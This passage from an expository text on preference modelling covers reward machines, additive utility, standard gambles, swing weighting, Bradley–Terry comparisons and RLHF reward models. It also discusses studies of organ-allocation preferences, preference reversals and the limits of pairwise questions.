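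Temporal logic expresses such rules more compactly. It adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a designer can write "always, if he has promised, he eventually visits". *DeepDFA* (2026) shows how a program can turn rules about finite sequences into a machine that tracks progress. A rule like this distinguishes keeping a promise from breaking it, but it doesn't represent how bad breaking it would be. A reward machine can represent that as a number.

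Several extensions address limits of the basic reward machine. *About Time* (2025) adds time limits and penalties for delay, so a machine can represent a promise to visit by Friday. To represent someone's wish to return as many favours as she has received, a machine needs a counter, because a fixed number of memory states can't count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) surveys versions with counters and other kinds of memory. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, so the designer doesn't have to write out every rule.

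Recognising events is often the weakest point of a reward machine. A standard reward machine needs something to label what happens, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes a version that reads the state directly. This helps when the state contains a battery level or a position, but it doesn't determine whether someone who said "I'll see what I can do" made a promise.

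### What a more expressive form costs

The most general form avoids ruling out in advance anything the person cares about, but it can require a very large amount of information. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two people, assuming only that utility is monotone, meaning that an outcome never gets worse by improving on one objective while staying the same on the others. In the worst case, the number of bits the two people must provide for a program to find the outcome with the highest total utility grows exponentially with the number of objectives, even if the program is allowed to fail a third of the time.

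The proof uses outcomes that do equally well on half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. No such outcome is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person with monotone preferences can accept or reject each one separately. Six objectives give 20 such outcomes, twenty give 184,756, and forty give about 138 billion. Suppose two people each have an arbitrary list of acceptable outcomes. To maximise their total utility, the program has to find an outcome on both lists if there is one. By a standard theorem, even checking whether the lists overlap can take a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries.

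One person can still tell a program what she wants. With twenty objectives, she could name her favourite of the 184,756 outcomes in 18 bits. The difficulty comes from combining two people's tastes, or from asking questions whose answers give very little information. If she accepts only one of the outcomes and can only compare them in pairs, each answer rules out at most two, so finding the one she accepts could take about 92,000 questions.

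Additive utility can be learned from far fewer comparisons. If utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the minimum number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives and to the number of digits of accuracy. With six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues' method needed about 40 questions per person. The reduction comes entirely from assuming that the objectives don't interact, so additive utility is worth using only if that assumption is nearly true.

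Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every representation involves a tradeoff between what it can express and the space and computing it needs. A list of comparisons between complete futures could express almost anything, but it would take enormous space and help little with choices that weren't on it. Some utility functions would be too hard to compute, even for the person whose preferences they represent. For example, someone could prefer road networks that allow a short tour of every town, but checking whether a network has one can take an impractical amount of computing.

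A sensible designer therefore starts with the simplest form that might work and adds structure only where it fails. If the tenant's scores add up except for lease and furniture, those two features need a joint table and the rest can stay as they are. These are common signs that the form is wrong:

| Sign | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The user's order for one feature reverses when another changes | The model adds features that interact | A joint score or a CP-net |
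| Changing the range of a feature changes the recommendations | The weights no longer match the scales | Set the weights again from trade-offs |
| Most real choices come out unranked | The model has no trade-offs | Weights, or a few questions about them |
| The program gives up large benefits to avoid tiny risks | The priority ordering is too strict | A fixed cap or a large weight |
| A small bonus doesn't settle what looked like a tie | A single number hides a gap in the ranking | Vectors with a partial order |
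| The program ignores promises once the conversation is over | The state leaves out relevant history | An extra state variable or a reward machine |
| Each new feature multiplies the number of questions | The form is too general | Independence assumptions, tested on a few cases |

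## Asking people what they prefer

To model the tenant's preferences among flats, a designer needs scores for each rent, commute and amount of light, and a weight for each of the three. The designer can get these by asking her for numbers, offering her gambles, asking which improvements she values most, or showing her pairs of flats. Some of these methods are much harder for the person answering than others, and they can produce quite different numbers for the same person.

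### Ratings and gambles

Direct rating is the quickest procedure. Health researchers often give patients a 100-millimetre line that runs from the worst imaginable health to perfect health, and ask them to mark where a condition belongs. British government guidance on comparing policies, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends a similar method, in which the best option on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and experts place the others in between.

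Patients understand the line easily. But according to *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, researchers often don't accept the marks as true utilities, because marking a line involves no risk. The traveller from the first lottery example might rate Bangkok at 60 on a line from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 100. She might still refuse to swap Bangkok for a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, because she would hate to end up in Amsterdam. A program that used 0.60 as Bangkok's utility would take that gamble for her.

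The traveller's earlier choice between Bangkok and a lottery was a standard gamble, a question that includes risk. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* gives an example from surgery. The interviewer asks the patient to choose between a certain good breast reconstruction and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient takes the gamble, the interviewer lowers the chance of an excellent result to 90% and asks again.

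Suppose a patient takes the gamble at 95%, 90% and 85%, but chooses the certain result at 80%. The interviewer then tries 82%, and she finds the two equally good. With a poor reconstruction at 0 and an excellent one at 1, the utility of a good one is

0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.82.

Her earlier answers also showed that the utility was between 0.80 and 0.85, because she refused the gamble at 80% and took it at 85%.

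That took five choices to get one number, and the patients in the study had seven intermediate outcomes to value. The questions are also hard. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes an earlier attempt to run the procedure by post, which failed because many patients struggled to understand the task. If the patient weights chances as prospect theory describes, 0.82 is too high, as 0.75 was for Bangkok.

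### Weighing improvements

Swing weighting sets the weights of an additive model without any gambles. The tenant imagines a flat with the worst value on every scale, which is dark, an hour from work and costs £1,500 a month. She then picks the one feature she would most like to improve to the best value on its scale. She chooses to cut the rent to £900, so that improvement gets 100 points. She rates the other improvements against it, giving 60 points to a ten-minute commute and 40 to a bright flat. Dividing each figure by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ones she used to compare Canal Street, Mill Lane and Park Road.

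The points, like the weights, depend on the range of the options being compared. In the government guidance's example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should have little weight in their choice if every car on their list is about equally safe. Official exercises on organ allocation in the United States seem to invite the mistake of ignoring the range. Zilberstein and colleagues quote a description in which participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important. Without a range, participants can't tell whether "distance" means an extra 50 miles or an extra 1,000.

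Even with clear ranges, people's answers depend on the procedure. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) had 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium do both swing weighting and 12 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in five-year survival, tiredness, skin problems, hair loss and how patients received them. Survival received the most weight under both methods, but its share of the total was 31–33% in swing weighting and 59–63% in the paired choices.

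A gap of that size can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of surviving five years from 10% to 20%, but raises the risk of extreme tiredness from 10% to 60%. Assume that value changes at a constant rate along each scale. With the Italian patients' average weights from the paired choices, the gain is 0.21 and the loss is 0.16, so the treatment is worth having. With their swing weights, the gain is 0.11 and the loss is 0.19, so the treatment is not worth having.

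The likely cause is that the rating task didn't limit the total points patients could give. A patient who gives survival 100 points and the other four improvements about 50 each gives survival a weight of only a third. For survival to reach 63%, the other four would have to share about 59 points in total. When 14 of the patients later divided a fixed 100 points, their weights were closer to those from the paired choices, though 14 people are too few for this to be conclusive. Veldwijk and colleagues favour paired choices for now. Neither set of weights has been checked against the treatments patients later chose, so agreement with the paired choices doesn't prove that weights are accurate.

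Swing weighting was no easier for these patients. In both countries, between 64% and 75% of them found each task easy or very easy. But caregivers who took a pilot swing-weighting survey for *Treatment preferences in spinal muscular atrophy* found it difficult and used shortcuts, so the researchers simplified it.

### What one comparison reveals

A pairwise comparison asks only which of two options is better. Suppose options have two features, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights w and 1 − w. If someone prefers an option scoring (0.8, 0.3) to one scoring (0.4, 0.9), then

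0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w),

which simplifies to 0.4w > 0.6(1 − w), so w is above 0.6. A single answer has ruled out three fifths of the possible weights.

A good next question would ask her to compare (0.6, 0.1) with (0.4, 0.9). These two tie when w is 0.8, the middle of the remaining range, so either answer halves the range. Five questions of this kind would narrow its width from 0.4 to 0.0125. Comparing (0.8, 0.3) with (0.5, 0.5) would add no information, because she will choose the first whenever w is above 0.4, which is already established.

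Cutting-plane methods do the same with more features. With three features, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each answer cuts a piece off along a straight line. The program finds a point near the centre of the remaining region and constructs two options that the person would value equally if those weights were correct. Either choice should then remove a large piece. If the region is long and thin, the program chooses the pair so that the cut shortens it.

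A careless answer can permanently rule out the true weights. One precaution is to keep any weights under which the person's answer would have been only slightly wrong. Bayesian methods go further and never rule out weights because of one unlikely answer. They give each possible set of weights a probability, and raise or lower it according to how well those weights predict the person's answers.

Probabilities also let a program calculate the value of a question before asking it. Suppose a program has to choose between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.9) for someone, and assigns equal probability to her w being 0.8 or 0.4. Each option is worth 0.70 to her under one weight and 0.50 under the other, so the expected utility is 0.60 whichever it picks. If it asks her to compare them and she answers reliably, it can give her the better one, worth 0.70, so the question is worth 0.10. If she gives the right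 answer only 80% of the time, following it yields 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, and the question is worth 0.06. A question has no value if she would answer it the same way under both weights.

Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of information, and the program asks the question for which it is highest. Pigozzi and colleagues note that planning a whole sequence of questions is impractical for all but trivial problems, so programs usually plan only the next question.

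They also describe a method that needs no probabilities. The program provisionally picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's maximum regret is the most the person could lose by having it instead of another option. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, she could lose up to 0.6 with (0.8, 0.3) and up to 0.4 with (0.4, 0.9). The program picks the second and asks her to compare it with the first, the option that could beat it by the most. This focuses the questions on the decision, but the basic method can't handle mistaken answers.

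### When answers are noisy

To learn from mistaken answers, a program needs a model of how often people make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes mistakes less likely as the difference in utility grows:

P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A)))

If the utilities are equal, she picks each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, she picks A about 73% of the time, and gaps of 2 and 3 raise this to 88% and 95%. We can also estimate the gap from her choices. If she picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap is about 1.

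Adding 10 to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. Doubling every utility does change them, because a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2. A gap on a Bradley–Terry scale therefore measures how consistently people choose one option over another, which isn't the same as how strongly they prefer it. Almost everyone would take £101 over £100 every time, which implies a huge gap, though the extra pound hardly matters to them.

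The model also assumes that each option has a single score, whatever it is compared with. If she picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that she picks A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores fits someone who tends to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model treats the choices that don't fit as mistakes, but they may be signs that she has no settled preference.

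### Training chatbots on comparisons

The same formula lets developers train chatbots on human judgment, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give each reply a score, so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made. The training minimises

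loss = −log P(the reply people picked over the one they rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores the rejected reply 1 point higher than the one people picked. That gives their choice a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. If training reverses the gap, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model can score replies that nobody has compared. The chatbot then writes new replies, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

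A score leaves out much of a person's judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a choice without an explanation doesn't show which qualities of the reply decided it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

Pooling many people's choices hides their disagreements too. Suppose two thirds of people always prefer a brief reply and one third always prefer a detailed one. The brief reply wins 67% of comparisons, so the model scores it 0.69 higher. The score would be the same if everyone mildly preferred brevity and chose the brief reply two thirds of the time. The developer should offer two styles in the first case, but one would do in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify such groups, and that people would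 have to rank at least three replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the pooled score reflects an unstated rule for combining people's votes rather than a neutral human preference, and direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

By 2026, human comparisons were only one of several training signals. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics. A rubric lists explicit criteria for a good reply. A language model judges the reply on each criterion, and a program combines the results into a single reward. The labels in a comparison dataset may now come from an AI system too.

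*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls comparisons common, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that many developers' pipelines collect them from people. Developers using the newer rewards also still need to know what people want. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody has to decide how much a shorter or clearer proof should count. A rubric that adds up scores for accuracy, tone and brevity is an additive utility function, and it needs weights. Developers who make up those weights skip elicitation, which the older method at least attempted.

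### Who should get the next heart?

Chatbot developers pool quick judgments from many people. Zilberstein and colleagues instead questioned a few people at length to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States.

Earlier studies typically asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. Someone may favour the sickest patient because she wants fewer people to die waiting, without realising that very sick recipients may live only a short time after the operation. The new study therefore asked people to compare what whole allocation systems would achieve. In one question, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But 95 fewer patients a year would receive a transplant within a year of listing, and the transplant rate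 for patients from deprived communities would be 5.5 percentage points lower. Participants could choose either option or answer that it was too close to call.

The program assumed an additive utility over six outcomes. It asked up to 30 cutting-plane questions, then switched to a method that guarantees a certain level of accuracy if people answer consistently. That method starts with millions of possible sets of weights, asks the participant to make enough comparisons to sort a small sample of them, and discards every set that the sorted order rules out. In simulations with noisy answers, the combination had 30% less error than a leading rival method that needed about as many questions.

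The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it, 14 of them with doctorates. They answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after 8.3 questions on average. The final weights therefore come from a small, highly educated group willing to make dozens of painful trade-offs.

Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding questions that participants found too close to call. Agreement on the remaining questions rises to 93.6% if wrong predictions count as right when the fitted utilities differ by no more than 0.1. The stricter figures are the right ones for judging how well the program would choose between two close options.

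Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing, which let the researchers test the additive form. People might have had thresholds or principles that no weighted sum could represent but that a language model could pick up from their explanations. Three language models used each person's answers and explanations to predict the test answers, and got between 64.6% and 73.1% right. With the fitted utility function as a hint, the best reached 79.2%, but the function alone scored 82.3%, a lead of only four answers out of 130. The explanations didn't help these models, but a stronger model might well overturn such a small lead.

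The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting objective. They tested it in a simulator using records of patients and donors from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, and with a greedy policy that always chooses the patient who would gain the most years of life. They also calculated a hindsight optimum, the best a planner could have done knowing every future donor and patient.

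| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | New policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
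| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If the simulator is right, the new policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, so almost any reasonable weights would favour it. Its utility is 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the current policy. But the greedy policy, which uses none of the elicited weights, reaches 0.92, achieving more than nine tenths of that improvement. The elicitation seems to have mattered most for fairness, since the new policy gives noticeably more transplants than the greedy one to patients from deprived communities and to those who are hard to match.

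The ratios also depend on where the utility scale starts. Zero is the utility of a system with the worst value on every outcome's scale, so different end points would change both 0.66 and 0.95. Comparing differences in utility avoids this. The new policy achieves 84% of the possible improvement from the current policy to the hindsight optimum, and the greedy policy achieves 77%.

A more basic limit is that the researchers scored the new policy with the same utility function they had trained it to maximise. A high score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but can't show that the function is right. If participants care about something missing from the six outcomes, such as whether patients who have waited longest get their turn, a policy could ignore it and still score 1.00. The score also can't justify averaging participants' weights. The weights on survival without a transplant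 had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so participants disagreed a lot about how much waiting-list deaths should count. A more independent test would be to show patients, doctors and members of the public the simulated results of each policy, without labels, and ask which they prefer.

### Asking in conversation

Forty comparisons of six numbers are too many to ask of someone choosing a drink. People can instead answer a language model's questions in ordinary words, and one reply can provide information that might take several comparisons to establish. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system for requests that several actions would satisfy, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich."

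CLIPR starts with examples of the requests it will handle and the actions available, but not the right answers. A language model looks for features that vary among the actions and that the user hasn't discussed yet, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about one of them. It keeps asking until it judges that it has enough information or runs out of questions. It then writes a short list of rules, which the same model or another one uses to choose actions.

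In a published excerpt, the system asks whether the user likes cold or hot drinks with a meal, and the user says always cold. The user also wants to avoid caffeine after 2 pm and prefers healthy snacks because they are on a diet. The system produces sensible rules, but they don't quite match what the user said. One is to avoid caffeine "after lunch", which would forbid a 1 pm coffee for someone who eats at noon. Another prioritizes healthy snacks but doesn't record the diet, so nothing in the rules would prompt the system to ask again when the diet ends.

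The system can also correct its rules. It tracks how often users accept its decisions, and if the rate drops unusually far, it may ask a follow-up question and propose a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions made since the last change. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check blocked 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks. They wrote one artificial set of preferences for each, and had a language model play the user. They compared CLIPR with GATE, which also asks questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, and with CIPHER, which learns from corrections. The figures below are averages over four language models, using the better of two versions of CIPHER:

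| Tasks | No preference information | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Even so, it put more than half of the objects in the wrong place. A few general rules can't easily cover where one household keeps hundreds of different things.

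The researchers then ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five initial questions about kitchen preferences. On tasks like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR scored 87.3%, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and the researchers report a significant advantage only over CIPHER. Writing rules therefore helped a lot on familiar tasks, but may have added little to a good transcript on new ones. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort than the other two.

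All the methods in the study worked from the same fixed set of preferences, so that differences in accuracy would come from the methods. The results are good evidence that people can communicate a known set of preferences in a few minutes of conversation. They are much weaker evidence about someone like Aethelred, who told his financial planner that he wanted to retire at 60 but turned out not to want that. A system that asked him five clear questions could have written "retire at 60" as its first rule, and he would probably have agreed that it was accurate.

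## Checking whether the answers express a settled preference

People can answer a question about their preferences without having formed a preference beforehand, as Aethelred did when he told his financial planner that he wanted to retire at 60. Psychologists and economists test for this by asking for the same preference in two ways, or by repeating a question, and seeing whether the answers agree.

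### The likelier win and the larger prize

The best-known failure of such a test is preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair, the P bet, had a higher probability of winning. The other, the $ bet, had a larger prize. This pair comes from a later experiment:

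| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | $4, with 35 chances in 36 | $1, with 1 chance in 36 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | $16, with 11 chances in 36 | $1.50, with 25 chances in 36 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the P bet and then put a higher price on the $ bet. Suppose someone does this, with prices of $3.50 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. If each price is the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet, then

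P bet ≻ $ bet ~ $5 ≻ $3.50 ~ P bet,

and she prefers the P bet to itself. In the first of the three experiments, 127 of 173 students priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to differences in how people price a bet and how they choose between two. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. Starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

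The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect had no bearing on economics. They listed 13 possible explanations. One was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, and subjects might have suspected them of deception. Another was that the subjects had too little reason to think carefully. To test this, they paid one group a flat fee and let another play for real money.

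They also gave the second group a reason to state honest prices. Each subject named the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and a random device then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she kept it and played it. If the bet was worth $4 to her, she might miss an offer of $4.50 by asking for $5, or have to sell for $3.50 by asking for $3.

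The effect persisted. When subjects had chosen the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time with the flat fee and 70% of the time with real money. When they had chosen the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 11% of the time with the flat fee and 13% with real money.

Other economists objected that the selling procedure encourages honest prices only if people satisfy the independence axiom, which many don't. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman answered this in 1990 with a payment scheme that depended only on which bet a subject priced higher. They also had subjects compare each bet directly with a fixed sum of money, to find out what caused the reversals. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $ bet alone, and only about a tenth came from circular choices.

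### Constructed or badly measured?

Slovic and many other psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, the person works out a value for the $ bet on the spot, rather than looking up a stored value and reporting it with some error. She does this differently when asked for a price than when asked to choose. If she had no value before either question, a program can't recover a true value by averaging her answers.

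The reply is that people may have settled preferences even if the questions measure them badly. The 1990 results give this some support, since most of the inconsistency came from one kind of question. Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so early answers may be erratic even if later ones are not. This is plausible for weekly grocery shopping but less helpful for retirement or a choice of surgery, which most people face once.

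The remedy depends on whether the person already has a preference. If they do, the designer needs a better question or more answers to the same one. If they don't, the designer has to help them form one or accept a gap in the model. Studies of how people would allocate kidneys suggest that both situations can arise in a single questionnaire.

### The same two patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed answers from 52 participants in the larger of their two studies.

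One of the hard comparisons was between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

In one of three hard comparisons, participants chose patient A 53% of the time. To measure stability, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often each participant gave their more frequent answer. The average was 86% for this comparison and 86–88% across the three hard ones. It was at least 99% for three easy comparisons. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

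Two answers from the same person conflict more often than a stability of 86% might suggest. Someone who picks patient A on eight occasions out of ten has a stability of 80%, but two of her ten answers chosen at random will disagree 36% of the time (16 of the 45 possible pairs).

The best predictor of whether someone switched answers was how close the two patients' scores were in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of her answers. She was more likely to switch when the scores were similar. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the comparison above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability either, because one of the easy comparisons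 also differed on all five features.

Unstable answers are a problem for any program that selects its own questions. Cutting-plane methods look for pairs that the person would value almost equally, and she is most likely to change her answers to those pairs a week later.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different days agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models of an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on just 89% of pairs.

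A participant who switches answers may still have a consistent policy. If she regards the two patients as equally deserving, she can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her mind. Forced choices can't distinguish this from confusion or a real change of view.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers split participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their repeated answers and once by the stability of the models fitted to each session. A neural network trained on each person's own answers made errors on new comparisons 16 percentage points more often for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable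 half on both.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a program should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

### What people say while choosing

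An interview can supply some of those reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to talk through three kidney decisions, two of which came from the hard comparisons in the earlier study. Their accounts differed from a weighted sum in several ways:

- Thresholds: one participant counted having dependents as important but saw no real difference between one child losing a parent and two.
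- Dismissed differences: the same participant ignored a two-year gap in waiting time because it seemed small next to the gap in life expectancy.
- Priorities: another participant compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close.
- Interactions: two participants thought dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young.

An additive model that gives every dependent the same weight misrepresents the first participant. If her first dependent is worth 10 points and the second nothing, a weight of 5 is too low for the first and too high for the second. The designer has to replace the count with a yes-or-no feature for whether the person has any dependents, because more answers won't fix the problem.

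Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who guesses at a missing fact may guess differently next time, which could make her answers look inconsistent even if her values haven't changed.

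Most participants felt that assigning weights to features described their thinking well, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. The interviews also can't measure how much accuracy a simple model loses. In the heart-allocation study, an additive function predicted people's answers at least as well as language models given their explanations. A model can therefore misrepresent people's reasoning and still predict most of their choices, though it may fail on unusual cases where a threshold or an interaction matters.

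### Several priorities in one person

One interviewee chose a patient with a dependent over one who would live longer, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced-choice dataset would record this answer the same way as an easy one.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model what the dataset leaves out. They suppose that a person judges a decision rule by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. She might want a rule for allocating kidneys to save as many years of life as possible and also to protect people with dependents. Each priority has a weight and ranks all the rules. When she faces a choice between A and B, the model adds up the weighted evidence for A and for B separately.

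Two quantities then determine her state of mind. The total of the two sums measures how much is at stake for her, and the difference between them measures how clearly one side wins. If the total is below a threshold, she is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference is too small a share of it, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a clear preference. Suppose the first threshold is 0.25 and a clear preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the total:

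| Comparison | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has three young children, B would live much longer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| A and B are almost identical | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts for both rows that she will choose A slightly more than half the time. If she is indifferent, a program can safely pick either patient on her behalf, but if she is conflicted, picking one settles a question that she takes seriously and hasn't answered.

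Conflict in this sense needn't be permanent. She may resolve it after more thought, or the two values may be incommensurable for her.

### Sincere answers, wrong rule

A second problem arises even if the person is never undecided. Some priorities, such as proportionality, concern the pattern of decisions as a whole, so which choice they support in one case depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si call these priorities inseparable. A small case shows how proportionality can mislead a program.

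A mobile clinic visits one of two districts, North or South, on Monday and again on Thursday. Leila thinks visits should match population, which is 55% in North and 45% in South. We can score a timetable by how far it departs from those shares:

score = −(North's share − 0.55)² − (South's share − 0.45)².

| Monday | Thursday | Score |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | −0.405 |
| North | South | −0.005 |
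| South | North | −0.005 |
| South | South | −0.605 |

Leila's best timetables send the clinic to each district once. But she answers the program's questions one day at a time, beginning with "Where should the clinic go on Monday?" If Thursday's visit is to South, choosing North on Monday scores 0.600 higher than choosing South. If Thursday's visit is to North, choosing South scores 0.400 higher. She doesn't know where Thursday's visit will be and gives both possibilities equal weight, so North scores 0.100 higher on average. She therefore answers "North" for Monday, and the same reasoning leads her to answer "North" for Thursday.

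The program infers that Leila always prefers North, so it sends the clinic there twice and never to South. This schedule scores −0.405. Leila answered both questions sincerely and sensibly, and would give the same answers tomorrow. A single question comparing two whole timetables would have revealed the mistake.

With equal target shares, the two possibilities would cancel exactly, so her concern for proportionality wouldn't affect her answers, and any weaker priority would decide them. Suppose someone gives 90% of the weight to treating two people equally and 10% to helping one of them, who is her relative. Asked about one good at a time, she favours her relative each time. The program learns to give the relative both goods, which is worth 0.10 by her weights, whereas giving each person one good is worth 0.95.

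Flanigan and Si prove three general results about this:

1. Bradley–Terry and similar models are equivalent to the special case in which every priority can be judged one decision at a time and the person is never indifferent or conflicted.
2. If the evidence from a priority cancels exactly in every comparison, removing that priority changes the person's answers only in how noisy they are.
3. No method that relies on single-case comparisons alone can therefore recover the weight of such a priority, however many answers it collects.

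The theorems assume that a person asked about one decision considers every way the rule might handle the others, without giving any of them special status. Real people may instead picture the current policy. If Leila knows that the clinic has always gone to North on Thursdays, she will answer "South" for Monday, and her answer will reflect her concern for proportionality. But the program would then need a record of what she was picturing, which a standard questionnaire doesn't collect.

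### What "I can't decide" adds

Flanigan and Si studied indecision by simulating 40 people, each with random weights on five features. A program questioned each simulated person about pairs of candidates and estimated the weights. The simulations used only priorities that can be judged one case at a time.

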